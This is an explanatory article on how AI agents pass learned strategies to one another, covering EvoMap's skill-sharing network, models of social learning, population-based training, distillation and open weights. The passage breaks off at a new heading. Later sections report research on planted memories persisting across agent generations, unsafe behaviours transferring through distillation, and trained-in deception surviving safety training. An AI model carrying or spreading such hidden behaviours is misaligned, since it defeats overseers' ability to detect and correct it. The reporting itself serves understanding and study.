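# How AI agents share and inherit learned strategies

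## What it means for one agent to inherit a strategy from another

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model works towards a goal over many steps, using tools to carry out the actions it chooses. An agent can pass on a method that worked by saving it as text or code, which another agent then loads and uses. Neither model is retrained. Since February 2026, agents have done this on EvoMap, a public network, under rules that the company of the same name calls the Genome Evolution Protocol (GEP).

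Suppose a coding agent's request to an outside service times out and the program stops with an error. The agent tries several repairs and finds that it works to retry the request a limited number of times, with a longer pause before each attempt. It publishes this repair on EvoMap's central server, the Hub. Later, a stranger's agent running on a different company's model meets the same error, finds the repair on the Hub and applies it. The sample record in EvoMap's instructions for agents, which Open Skill Index's *Openclaw-master-skills evomap* reproduces, describes a fix of this kind. The fix changes ten lines in one file, has worked three times in a row, and can be found by searching for the name of the error.

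In *What is GEP?*, EvoMap promises that a Claude agent can adopt a solution from a GPT-4 agent because the shared record describes behaviour and contains no model weights. The example is an illustration, and EvoMap offers no measured case. *Behind EvoMap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of the network, counts downloads of a record separately from cases where an agent gets the downloaded record to work. A solution can therefore pass from one agent to another without working for the agent that receives it.

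An agent's *model* is a large language model (LLM), which consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn input text into output text. The *context* is the text available to the model at a given moment: the task, the conversation so far, and the results of earlier actions. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) calls this the agent's short-term memory, and it lasts only as long as the session. The model acts by writing a tool request in a set format. The surrounding program then runs the tool and adds the output to the context.

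A *strategy* is a reusable way of handling a class of tasks, such as steps to follow, errors to avoid or code to run. One example is "retry with growing pauses". The term excludes facts about a single occasion, such as "the payment server is down this morning". *Inheritance* means that one agent adopts, with or without changes, a strategy that another agent learned. The agents need not have a common origin, and the receiver need not benefit.

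### Messages, tool calls and delegation

Agents exchange a lot without inheriting strategies from one another. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) separates skills, which package know-how for reuse, from protocols, which set the terms on which agents call tools, hand over tasks and manage permissions. EvoMap (2026) makes a similar distinction in a press release. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects AI systems to tools and data, Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different vendors work together, and GEP is supposed to preserve a solution after the session that produced it ends.

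That is marketing, but the timeout case supports it. If the stranger's agent asks another agent whether the service is down, it learns only the service's current state. If it calls a tool that retries requests, the know-how stays inside the tool. If it delegates the whole job, another agent fixes the error and the first doesn't learn how. It can handle the next timeout by itself only if it inherits the strategy.

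An agent inherits a strategy when it keeps a method that it can use again, however it receives the method. EvoMap, for example, lets agents send each other direct messages, separately from publishing to the Hub, and a message can contain a strategy. If the receiver saves the advice and uses it again later, it has inherited the strategy. A skill can also include scripts, in which case the receiver inherits a tool along with the instructions for using it.

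### Three ways to copy behaviour

Wang, Ren and Zhang (2026), in *From Procedural Skills to Strategy Genes*, give a notation that makes the mechanics plain. (Zhang is EvoMap's founder.) Start with the record of an agent's earlier attempts at some kind of problem. Boil it down to a reusable object r, which could be a page of instructions or a few lines of warnings. Then give r, together with a new task x, to a model with parameters θ. The model produces an answer y:

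y ~ p_θ(y | x, r)

The symbol ~ means that the model draws y from a probability distribution, here the distribution over answers given x and r. The parameters θ are the same before and after. All the change comes from r, and r counts as doing something only if, on a fair share of tasks, the distribution differs from the one the model would have used with no r at all:

p_θ(y | x, r) ≠ p_θ(y | x, ∅)

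In one task, a model has to write a program that finds peaks in light-absorption spectra. It repeatedly gives the peak-finding function a minimum distance in wavelength units, when the function expects a number of data points. A strategy for this task includes a short line about converting the units first. The model could already write the program and call the function, but the added line makes this error less likely.

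Wang and colleagues' definition excludes parameter changes, prompts written for a single occasion, and the mere recall of an earlier conversation. *Skill-R1* (2026) uses nearly the same set-up, in which a skill steers a "frozen" model from outside its parameters, so the notation isn't unique to EvoMap.

The formula has two consequences. First, the receiver has its own θ, so the same r can produce a different shift in a different model, and a strategy that helped the model that wrote it may not help another. This matters somewhat less when r includes a script, because the model only has to decide to run it, and the script then does the same thing whichever model started it, at least on a similar machine. Second, removing r from the context returns the model to p_θ(y | x, ∅), although any files the agent changed in the meantime stay changed.

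Distillation works on θ. A teacher model produces outputs, and somebody trains a student model on them. Training moves the student's parameters from θ to some new value θ′, and from then on the student answers

y ~ p_θ′(y | x)

with no r anywhere. The student carries the behaviour into every task, whether or not anyone asked for it there. There is also no line of text to read or delete, because the training has spread its effect over the parameters.

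With open weights, a developer publishes θ itself. Anyone who downloads it can compute p_θ(y | x) for any x, so they get everything the model can do, including things its developer never noticed. They can also train it further to get their own θ′.

Actual systems mix these ways of inheriting. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026), each "child" model starts with its parent's adapter, a small set of extra weights passed on directly, as with open weights. Training then changes those weights, using 300 new examples of a new skill and 150 old ones from skills the child's lineage learned earlier. Over six generations, accuracy on the skills a lineage had learned stayed near 0.78 in two arms of the experiment and fell to 0.24 in another, so how well skills are retained when weights are inherited can depend on how the experimenter combines the lineages.

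### Variation, selection and inheritance

EvoMap uses the terms "genes" and "natural selection", which raises the question of whether strategies literally evolve. Biologists and philosophers have a standard test for this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, Richard Lewontin wrote in 1970 that Darwin's argument rests on three principles: variation (individuals differ), selection (those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce), and inheritance (parents resemble their offspring in what each contributes to later generations).

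When agents share text, the strategies are the individuals that evolve. They vary because agents write different repairs for the same timeout, or fetch a repair and alter it. Agents inherit them by copying, which computers do very accurately. GEP identifies each record by a hash of its content, so an unaltered copy has the same identifier and any change produces a new one. Selection occurs because some strategies are copied more than others. The Hub scores each record and hides those that score too low, agents choose among the rest, and their reports of use affect the scores.

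All three parts are therefore present, at least by design, but that doesn't mean the strategies get better. Lewontin's principles require that some variants leave more copies than others, whatever the reason. A timeout fix could spread because it works, because it came early, or because the scoring formula happens to reward long summaries.

A process that lacks any one of these conditions is not evolution in this sense. In the experiment with child models, the experimenter never removed a lineage, so the population had inheritance and recombination but no differential reproduction. When a firm copies one approved skill to all its agents, the process involves only inheritance.

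Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, reviews the standard formulations of this test, describes cases where they fail, and offers replacements. In one case, variants have the same average number of offspring, but the one that reproduces faster takes over. In another, a population meets every condition but doesn't evolve because selection holds it at a stable mixture. The speed problem looks especially hard to handle for text, which has no natural generation time. Richard Dawkins instead defined a replicator as anything of which copies are made, and he thought the theory could cover the spread of ideas. Godfrey-Smith objects that evolution needs only similarity across generations, not exact copying. By that standard, an agent that reads a fix and writes its own version has still inherited something.

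A strategy can also persist and spread independently of the agent that wrote it. *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world of LLM agents, treats the agents' survival and reproduction as one channel of evolution and the lasting artifacts they leave behind as another. On EvoMap, other agents can keep fetching an agent's timeout fix after that agent has gone offline for good.

### Learned traits that pass on

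One agent worked out the timeout fix while doing its job, and the next agent gets it ready-made. Software makes this kind of inheritance trivial, but it is mostly absent in biology. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed that organisms inherit traits their parents acquired during their lives, but biologists rejected the idea.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, work out what difference it makes to speed. In their model each individual takes one of two actions, and takes action a with an inherited probability f. Action a succeeds with probability p, and otherwise the other action does. Individuals that chose wrongly leave no offspring. A lineage grows fastest when f equals p, since it then spreads its bets in proportion to the odds. For any other f, the expected loss in log growth per generation is

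p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

If p is 0.8 and a lineage keeps f at 0.5, the loss is about 0.19, so in a typical generation the lineage ends up about 18 per cent smaller than it could have been, and the shortfall compounds. Under Darwinian rules, f never changes within a lineage, and the population adapts only as better lineages outgrow the rest, which can take arbitrarily long if those lineages start out rare. Under Lamarckian rules, individuals adjust f by learning and pass the adjusted value on, so the population can adapt without waiting for a rare lineage to take over. Lo and Zhao find that Lamarckian evolution is faster, provided the learning is effective enough, and faster still when agents generate several variants of themselves and keep the best.

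Which variant counts as "best" depends on what the agents measure. If they measure against the wrong target, having more variants leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner, even as the measured score keeps rising. The model is purely theoretical and doesn't estimate how often real evaluators miss their target. It does imply that faster inheritance alone is not a reason to think inheritance is good.

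Some biologists think the risks go far beyond bad timeout fixes. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" settings, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" settings, where selection arises from an open environment. In a commentary, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thought they had overstated how close it is. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) appeals to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty is no excuse for putting off cost-effective measures. This principle supports acting early but doesn't establish how close the danger is. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for measurable thresholds that regulators could use to decide when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls.

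EvoMap would be an odd case for such a regulator. The company wrote the scoring formula, as a breeder would, but agents in the client's automatic mode claim and carry out tasks with no person involved. The things that multiply are pieces of text, which do nothing until an agent loads them.

### Parents and strangers

In animals, genes travel almost entirely from parent to offspring. Bacteria also pass genes to unrelated bacteria, which biologists call horizontal gene transfer.

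Agents inherit strategies both from parents and from unrelated agents. *Code Is the Body* (2026) describes OurArk, a system that separates three routes. "Descent" copies a parent's whole software once to create a new, independent agent. "Inheritance", in OurArk's narrower sense, lets the descendant ask its parent for later changes, test them, and accept or refuse them; the parent can't force changes on it. "Learning" imports a published skill from any trusted agent, related or not. When an agent fetches a timeout fix from an unrelated agent, OurArk calls this learning, but it also counts as inheritance in the wider sense used here.

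How a strategy is passed on affects how far and how fast it spreads. A strategy that passes only from parent to offspring reaches new agents no faster than people or programs create offspring, and anyone who knows the agents' lineage knows which agents to check for it. A shared server can spread both good and bad repairs to any agent that searches for the relevant error, regardless of who runs the agent or what it descends from.

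Someone deciding whether to let an agent load a stranger's fix would want to know first whether it helps, and also what else comes with it and whether anyone can correct or withdraw it if it turns out to be bad. The formula guarantees only that r changes the receiver's behaviour, and the change can be for the worse. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that when agents inherit stored memories wholesale, one user's private information can reach an agent that serves somebody else, and planted memories can persist into later generations in the same way. A publisher can revoke a record on the Hub, but an agent that has already saved the fix has its own copy, and an agent that altered it has a version with a different identifier.

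## Copying among artificial agents before language models, 1988 to 2022

Researchers built programs and robots that copied one another's learned behaviour decades before language models existed. These agents passed on numbers instead of text: candidate solutions to a problem, robot controller settings, or neural network weights. Over the same period, anthropologists and biologists used simulated agents to study when copying is worthwhile. Copying saves an agent the effort of learning for itself, but if every agent copies, the population discovers nothing new.

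### Rogers's model of when copying pays

Rogers (1988), an anthropologist, built a small model of this problem in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* to test the common belief that if natural selection produced the capacity for culture, culture must on average make its bearers fitter. The model describes an imaginary species, the snerdwump, which can behave in one of two ways, only one of which is right at any time. The environment occasionally changes, after which either behaviour is equally likely to be right. Some snerdwumps learn for themselves and always find the right behaviour, but the effort of learning lowers their fitness. The rest copy a random member of the previous generation and avoid this loss.

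Say that correct behaviour is worth 1, learning alone costs 0.3, and an upset happens with probability 0.1 per generation. A snerdwump that learns for itself then always nets 0.7. For the copiers, let p be the share of the population that copies, and let q be the probability that a copied behaviour is still current, meaning that nothing has upset the environment since somebody learned it first-hand. With probability 1 − p, a copier picks an individual learner, whose behaviour was current at the time. With probability p it picks another copier, whose behaviour was current with probability q. In both cases the behaviour has to survive one more generation, which it does with probability 0.9:

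q = 0.9 × [(1 − p) + pq]

Solving for q gives

q = 0.9(1 − p)/(1 − 0.9p)

In the simplest version, outdated behaviour is always wrong and earns nothing, so q is both a copier's chance of being right and its average payoff. In Rogers's own version, outdated behaviour is right half the time by luck, but a wrong choice subtracts 1 from the payoff. Outdated behaviour therefore still averages zero, and q is still a copier's average payoff.

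When copiers are rare, they earn almost 0.9, compared with 0.7 for individual learners. They earn 0.82 when half the population copies and only 0.47 when nine in ten do. If everybody copies, they earn nothing, because nobody has looked at the environment for generations. Selection keeps adding copiers as long as they earn more than individual learners, and stops when the two groups earn the same, at p = 0.2/0.27, or about 0.74. Everyone then averages 0.7, the same as if copying had never evolved. Later researchers named this Rogers's paradox.

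The population would be better off with fewer copiers, because each new copier makes the behaviour available to the others slightly more outdated. When half the population copies, the average payoff is about 0.76, but a copier still earns more than an individual learner, so the share of copiers keeps rising until that advantage is gone.

Rogers acknowledged what his model left out. His copiers don't favour successful individuals or useful behaviours. They never improve what they copy, so its value can only decay. They also can't choose between copying and learning according to how good their information is. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence*, a later review of this work, describes many attempts to escape the paradox by changing the simulation. The paradox is fairly hard to remove, though. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed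 Bandit Game* reproduced it in a different game, in which each agent either always copied or always learned alone. In *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning*, copiers are selective about whom they copy, which can make their information more accurate than individual learning. But the accuracy has a ceiling, and selection can keep favouring copiers after the population reaches it.

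### The social learning tournament

For *Why Copy Others?* (2010), Rendell, Boyd and colleagues invited anyone to submit a rule for when to copy and offered €10,000 to the winner. They received 104 entries, most from academics. Two pupils at Westminster School in London came tenth with an entry named whenTheGoingGetsToughGetScrounging.

The entries controlled agents in a simulated population of 100. There were 100 possible behaviours, a few of which paid far more than the rest, and the payoffs changed at random over time. In each round an agent chose one of three moves:

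- *Innovate* revealed the payoff of a random behaviour that the agent didn't yet know.
- *Observe* showed it, with some error, what another agent was doing and how much that paid.
- *Exploit* performed a behaviour the agent already knew, and was the only move that earned anything.

Each agent had a 1 in 50 chance of dying each round. Agents with higher average payoffs were more likely to leave offspring, which usually inherited the parent's entry but none of its knowledge. An entry's score was its share of the population in the last quarter of a run. Entries first competed in pairs, and the ten best then competed together in 14,000 simulations covering 280 combinations of conditions.

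The winner was discountmachine, by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap. It learned almost entirely by observing, and it treated old information with suspicion. Suppose an agent recorded a payoff of w for some behaviour i rounds ago. Let m be its estimate of the average payoff of all behaviours, and c its estimate of the probability that a payoff changes in any one round. The agent then expected the behaviour to pay

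w(1 − c)^i + m[1 − (1 − c)^i]

If w is 10, m is 1 and c is 0.05, the expected payoff falls to about 4.2 after 20 rounds. The runner-up used the same formula. Discountmachine went further by discounting copied information more heavily where the environment changed faster, and by estimating whether another round of learning would raise later earnings by more than the earnings lost in that round.

Copying won because agents tend to perform the best behaviour they know. An agent that innovates gets a random behaviour, and most of those are poor, while one that observes gets a behaviour another agent has already chosen, even if it chooses whom to watch at random. Rendell's team checked this by changing the simulation so that copiers no longer benefited from other agents' choices, and copying then did badly. They also rewrote discountmachine so that it could only innovate, and it finished last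 of the ten. Against the original, this version established itself only when payoffs had about a 50 per cent chance of changing each round.

The result is stronger than it looks because innovating and observing each took one turn in the tournament, whereas Rogers's model penalises individual learning more than copying. In the first stage, 53 per cent of Observe moves taught the agent nothing new, mostly because it saw a behaviour it already knew. Good entries made up for this by learning rarely, and doing so just after payoffs had dropped.

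The tournament is a much weaker reply to Rogers's main point, that copying need not make a population better off. When the organisers filled a whole population with a single entry, the entries that had done best in the tournament tended to produce the lowest average payoffs. Heavy copiers relied on the discoveries of others, an effect Rendell and colleagues call parasitic. Even these populations managed as well as they did partly because copiers sometimes picked up the wrong behaviour by mistake and so discovered a new one. In *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011) report that without such errors, more copying went with lower average fitness (a correlation of −0.30). They also found that populations that copied a lot knew more behaviours and kept that knowledge for longer, but performed a narrower set of them.

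So an agent can benefit from copying while the group gains nothing or even loses. A firm that sees its own agent save time with a stranger's strategy learns very little about whether such copying helps the group.

### The Price equation

Rogers's copiers and the tournament's copiers face the same risk of stale information, but only the second group has somebody else's choices to draw on. An equation that George Price published in 1970 gives a way to keep the two effects apart. Take a set of strategies, each with a quality z. Each leaves some number of copies w, and each copy differs in quality from its original by Δz. If w̄ is the average number of copies, the change in average quality from one generation to the next is

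Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The first term measures selection through Cov(w, z), the covariance between a strategy's number of copies and its quality. The covariance is positive when better strategies leave more copies and negative when worse ones do. The second term measures transmission, the average change in quality between an original and its copies, weighted by the number of copies.

Suppose there are two strategies, of quality 0.8 and 0.4, so the average is 0.6. The better one leaves one copy and the worse one leaves three. If all the copies are perfect, the next generation has one strategy at 0.8 and three at 0.4, and average quality falls to 0.5. In the equation, w̄ is 2 and the covariance is −0.2, so selection contributes −0.1. If every copy is also 0.05 worse than its original, the transmission term is −0.05 and the average falls to 0.45.

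The equation is true of any set of numbers, so it can't predict which strategies will spread, but it is useful for diagnosis. Among Rogers's copiers, the selection term is zero on average because they copy at random, and the transmission term is negative because some of what they copy is out of date by the time they use it. In the tournament, the selection term was positive because agents displayed their best behaviours. On EvoMap, the selection term depends on which records agents reuse, and anything lost when a model rewords a strategy counts toward the transmission term.

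The transmission term can also be positive. If the receiver improves a strategy before passing it on, each generation starts with a better strategy than the last. Most of the engineering work was meant to achieve this.

### Memetic and cultural algorithms

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and makes new ones by combining and randomly altering the best. In the basic version, candidates do not learn during their lifetimes. Pablo Moscato added learning in 1989 and named the result a memetic algorithm. *A Tutorial for Competent Memetic Algorithms* (Krasnogor and Smith, 2005) describes the method as a combination of population evolution and local search, in which each individual improves by small steps.

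For example, suppose a program has to find a short route for a delivery van with 50 stops. It starts with a hundred random routes. It picks pairs of shorter ones as parents, splices each pair into a new route, and makes a random change. In the memetic step, the program reverses a stretch of the new route, keeps the change if the route gets shorter, and repeats this until no reversal helps. The improved route replaces a long one in the population, and the cycle starts again. The "meme" here is the method of improvement (reversing stretches), not the route. Some problems have several such methods, and the designer has to decide which to use and when.

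The designer also has to decide what happens to the improvement. In a Lamarckian version, the program writes the improved route back into the population, so offspring inherit what their parent learned, as agents do when they share text. In a Baldwinian version, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, the program scores a route by how good it became after local search but passes on the original. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed in 1987 that learning can still influence later generations in this second case. They simulated a network that worked only if all 20 of its switches were set correctly, with no reward for getting close. A random guess succeeds about once in a million tries. Each individual inherited some switches as fixed and set the others by trial and error during its life. Individuals that found the answer sooner left more offspring, and over the generations more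 and more switches were fixed in the right position from birth, even though no individual inherited what a parent had learned. *Evolution, Learning, and Culture* (Belew, 1990) built on their model to study how the three processes in its title could serve as patterns for algorithms.

Robert Reynolds introduced cultural algorithms in a conference paper, which the Genetic Programming Bibliography dates to 1994. In a cultural algorithm, the population shares a store of knowledge, the *belief space*, that is separate from any individual. Clever Algorithms, a collection of programming recipes, demonstrates the method by searching for the two numbers between −5 and 5 whose squares have the smallest sum. In each generation, the program scores the candidates and lets only the best contribute to the belief space. The belief space records the best solution found so far and the range of each number among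 the accepted candidates. The program then draws new candidates' values from these ranges. For example, if the first number in the accepted candidates always lies between −1.2 and 0.8, the program picks the next generation's first numbers from that range.

The belief space outlasts the individuals that contributed to it, as EvoMap's Hub does. It also addresses one of Rogers's omissions by letting only successful individuals teach. But because the whole population relies on the same store, if early successes cluster in the wrong region, the range can exclude the right answer for everyone. The toy problem has only one minimum, so it can't show this failure.

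### Robots that exchange controllers

A belief space needs something central to maintain it. In *Embodied Evolution*, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) instead let eight physical robots pass on their controllers without a central system. The robots' task was phototaxis, or moving towards a light, according to Freitas and Merkle (2004) in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

Each robot ran a small neural network and kept a tally of virtual energy, which rose when it reached the light. Robots occasionally broadcast one of their network's settings, slightly altered, to any robot nearby, and those with more energy did so more often. A robot that received a setting was more likely to replace its own with it if its energy was low. The settings of successful robots spread without any robot comparing the whole population or deciding who should reproduce. The evolved controllers outperformed one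 that the researchers had designed by hand.

Part of the appeal was that testing many robots in parallel saved time. Critics of evolutionary robotics had estimated that 100 generations of tests on a single robot could take about five years. Watson and colleagues point out that 100 robots would need 18 days. A decentralised system can also grow without any one computer becoming a bottleneck. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2017) reviews the work that followed, in which researchers moved from small groups to swarms.

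The exchange worked partly because the robots had identical bodies and networks, so a setting had the same effect in each of them. The same is true of the next technique, which copies far larger things.

### Population-based training

Anyone who trains a neural network has to choose *hyperparameters*, settings that govern the training. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the network's weights. The best values are hard to guess and often change as training goes on. Researchers usually trained many networks with different settings and kept the best one, which wasted most of the computing.

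Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, let the networks copy one another during training instead. In one common version, used for game-playing agents, the procedure runs like this:

1. Every network in the population trains for a while with its own hyperparameters.
2. The program scores each network on the measure that the researchers really care about, such as points in a game.
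3. A network in the bottom 20 per cent picks one of the top 20 per cent at random and replaces its own weights and hyperparameters with that network's.
4. It multiplies each copied hyperparameter by either 1.2 or 0.8, at random, and goes back to training.

In Price's equation, step 3 makes the selection term positive, and further training usually makes the transmission term positive as well. Inheritance is Lamarckian here too, because the copied weights include everything the better network has learned so far. The perturbation in step 4 supplies variation. Without it, the population would soon consist of nearly identical networks with the same settings.

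The DeepMind researchers compared this method with random search using the same number of networks. On a set of 3D navigation and puzzle levels, the best agent's average score was 93 per cent of human performance with random search and 106 per cent with the new method. On four Atari games the score rose from 147 to 181 per cent, but on StarCraft II tasks it rose only from 36 to 39. In machine translation, the method slightly improved on a training schedule that people had already tuned extensively. Copying only the weights or only the hyperparameters gave smaller gains than copying both.

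Jaderberg and colleagues mention that copying also lets the whole population benefit when one agent happens to explore a useful part of a game. But an agent can get a high score by chance on a few episodes without having found a better strategy, which is presumably why one version of the procedure copies only after a statistical test on the last ten scores. Populations of ten or fewer gave more erratic and sometimes poorer results, because the method is greedy and a small population can settle too early on a mediocre solution. Populations of twenty to forty were large enough for steady gains.

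The choice of score also matters. When the team trained networks to generate images, they selected networks using a quality score from one image classifier and reported the score from another. Selecting on the reported score could have produced networks that suited that classifier but weren't otherwise better.

### MOSAIC

In population-based training, it is safe to assume that the best network is worth copying because all the networks work on the same task. That assumption isn't safe when agents have different tasks, so MOSAIC, the current form of the idea for reinforcement learners (agents that learn from reward by trial and error), makes them selective about what they copy. *Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems* (Nath, Peridis and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. Vanderbilt University lists the paper in the 2026 proceedings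 of the AAAI conference.

Every agent has an identical neural network whose weights never change. Each agent instead learns a *mask*, a pattern that switches some of the connections on and the rest off. The mask turns the network into a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and is compact enough to send to other agents.

To find useful masks, an agent summarises its task as a list of numbers computed from 128 recent records of its observations, actions and rewards. Similar tasks give similar lists. The agent sends its list to the other agents, which reply with their own lists and current scores. It requests a mask only if the two lists have a cosine similarity above 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the other agent is scoring higher. It then blends the masks it receives with its own and continues training, adjusting its own mask and the weight of each mask in the blend.

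At the start, weaker agents give more weight to masks borrowed from others. An agent's own mask gets a weight of 0.5 + 0.5r, where r is the agent's score on a scale from 0 to 1, and the borrowed masks split the rest equally. For example, an agent with a score of 0.2 and three borrowed masks gives its own mask a weight of 0.6 and each borrowed mask about 0.13.

Sharing masks helped most on the hardest tasks. One benchmark had 28 tasks, in four unrelated families, that required agents to navigate branching trees of images. At the deepest level, an agent acting at random finds the reward less than once in a hundred million attempts. Agents that shared masks reached a total return of 26.0 out of 28 and failed on 2 tasks, while identical agents that didn't share reached 9.6 and failed on 18. The sharing agents solved the shallow trees first, and their masks then gave agents on deeper trees a starting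 point they couldn't find alone. On 14 navigation tasks in MiniHack, a simple game environment, sharing raised the best total return from 3.96 to 9.04.

On a third benchmark, MiniGrid, sharing made little difference to MOSAIC's final result, which was 11.67 with sharing and 10.78 without. The sharing agents reached three quarters of the maximum much sooner, after 119 rounds of training instead of 291. Even without sharing, MOSAIC beat the strongest rival method, which reached 8.83, so most of its lead on MiniGrid comes from something other than sharing.

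Nath and colleagues also removed the two filters one at a time, on the image trees. Without the similarity test, the total return fell from 26.0 to 20.1. Without the performance test, it ended almost as high, at 25.6, but the agents took about twice as long to get halfway to the maximum. Both filters, which are among the things Rogers left out of his model, therefore helped. The experiments don't address his main concern, however, because the tasks never changed, so a good mask never went out of date.

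Nath and colleagues warn that flawed or misaligned policies could spread rapidly through such a system. A high score doesn't rule out a flaw that has no effect on the score. A more immediate limit is that a mask works only on the network it was learned for, so an agent built on a different network would have to learn from the first agent's behavior instead.

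## Distillation and open weights, 2015 to 2026

Distillation works between models of different sizes and designs, because the student learns from the teacher's outputs. Releasing a model's weights passes on the whole network, which other people use to build new models. With either method, a model can inherit traits that nobody meant to pass on.

### Softened probabilities

Averaging the predictions of many networks usually works better than using one, but running them all for every user takes a lot of computation. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already shown that a single small network could learn to imitate such a group. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) generalised the method and called it distillation.

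"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" (2015) starts from the observation that the probabilities a good classifier gives to wrong answers contain useful information. A network that recognises a photo of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still many times more than it gives "carrot". The label "car" omits this information.

To make such differences visible, Hinton's team softened the teacher's probabilities. A classifier first gives each class i a score z_i, its logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities:

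q_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the logits are 10 for "car", 4 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot". At T = 1 the probabilities are about 0.9975, 0.0025 and 0.00005, and a student trained on them would learn little except that the answer is "car". At T = 5 they are 0.70, 0.21 and 0.09, so the ranking of the wrong answers noticeably affects training.

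The student trains at the same high temperature and goes back to T = 1 afterwards. If the true labels are known, its loss (the quantity that training reduces) combines them with the teacher's probabilities:

L = (1 − λ) T² H(p, q_T) + λ H(y, q_1)

In this formula, p is the teacher's softened probabilities, y is the true label, and q_T and q_1 are the student's probabilities at temperatures T and 1. H(a, b) is the cross-entropy, −Σ a_i log b_i, which is large when the student gives a low probability to what the target favours. The factor T² compensates for softening, which scales the first term's effect on the weights by about 1/T². Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a small λ, so that the teacher counted for much more than the labels.

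On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network (the student) was also trained to match the probabilities produced by the large one (the teacher), it made 74. Researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test, and 996 after the researchers increased its bias towards answering "3". They chose the size of that increase using the test itself, so the second figure is slightly optimistic. The student learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits, since some 2s look slightly like 3s.

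### Text and recorded actions

A language model makes a choice of this kind for every token, meaning every word or piece of a word, with its whole vocabulary as the classes. Developers who can see the teacher's probabilities can train on them directly. Those who can see only its text train the student to predict each token y_n that the teacher wrote in answer to a prompt x:

L = −Σ_n log p_θ(y_n | x, y_<n)

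The symbol y_<n means all the tokens before the nth. This is ordinary fine-tuning, except that a model generated the examples. The student trains on one token at each position instead of a full set of probabilities, so each example provides less information.

There is a third arrangement, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher only marks it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, give the student the first 64 tokens of a document and let it continue. At every position they compare the student's probabilities p_S with the teacher's p_T, using the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

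Σ_v p_S(v) log [p_S(v) / p_T(v)]

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary and is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every token. The student trains on text it generates itself, including its mistakes, rather than on text from the teacher.

Agent distillation applies the same idea to actions. The teacher works through tasks while the developer records its trajectories, which can include plans, tool calls and their results. The student then trains to produce the teacher's next step from everything before it. If it trains on enough trajectories in which an agent retries a timed-out request with growing pauses, it will start doing the same without having the strategy in its context. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) describes agent distillation as a common way to get a smaller, cheaper agent. Standard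 safety practice is to remove trajectories with unsafe content before training, on the assumption that the student can't learn what it never sees. Hinton's result with threes is an early reason to doubt that assumption.

### Open-weight descendants

Open weights are files of numbers, so anyone can copy them exactly. If someone trains a copy further, the result is a descendant of the published model.

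Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula for one weight matrix W₀:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. The rank r is the width of B, and α sets the strength of the correction. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. With a low rank, training can therefore change the model in only a few directions.

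Developers can also merge descendants. Suppose one person has fine-tuned a model with weights θ₀ for law, giving θ₁, and another has fine-tuned it for medicine, giving θ₂. A merger adds both changes to the common parent:

θ_merged = θ₀ + a(θ₁ − θ₀) + b(θ₂ − θ₀)

The numbers a and b set how much of each change to keep. If a weight started at 0.50 and is 0.56 in one child and 0.47 in the other, then with a = b = 1 the merged model gets 0.53. The two changes partly cancel, which may weaken both skills. The models need matching architectures and usually a common ancestor, because weights at the same position in two separately trained networks may not do the same job. A merged model has two parents, so model lineages can join as well as split.

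A descendant starts with all of its parent's flaws and loses one only if later training happens to change the weights behind it. Deliberate attempts to remove a flaw often fail. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which safety training suppressed a behaviour but left the underlying ability in place, and further fine-tuning easily brought it back. Anyone who downloads open weights can do that fine-tuning. Models resist such tampering better when dangerous material is removed from their original training data, but it is too late to do that by the time somebody builds a descendant. Dang and colleagues also cite 2024 work in which deceptive behaviour, deliberately trained into a model, survived standard safety training.

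An investigator needs an accurate record of a model's ancestry to trace a flaw to an earlier model. PolyPythia is a set of small open models meant for comparing training runs, and some of them supposedly started from different random weights. Tang and colleagues found that these models hadn't, and had to train two new ones to make the comparison. Since this error occurred in a research collection, the labels on casually uploaded models also deserve some suspicion.

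### Owls and numbers

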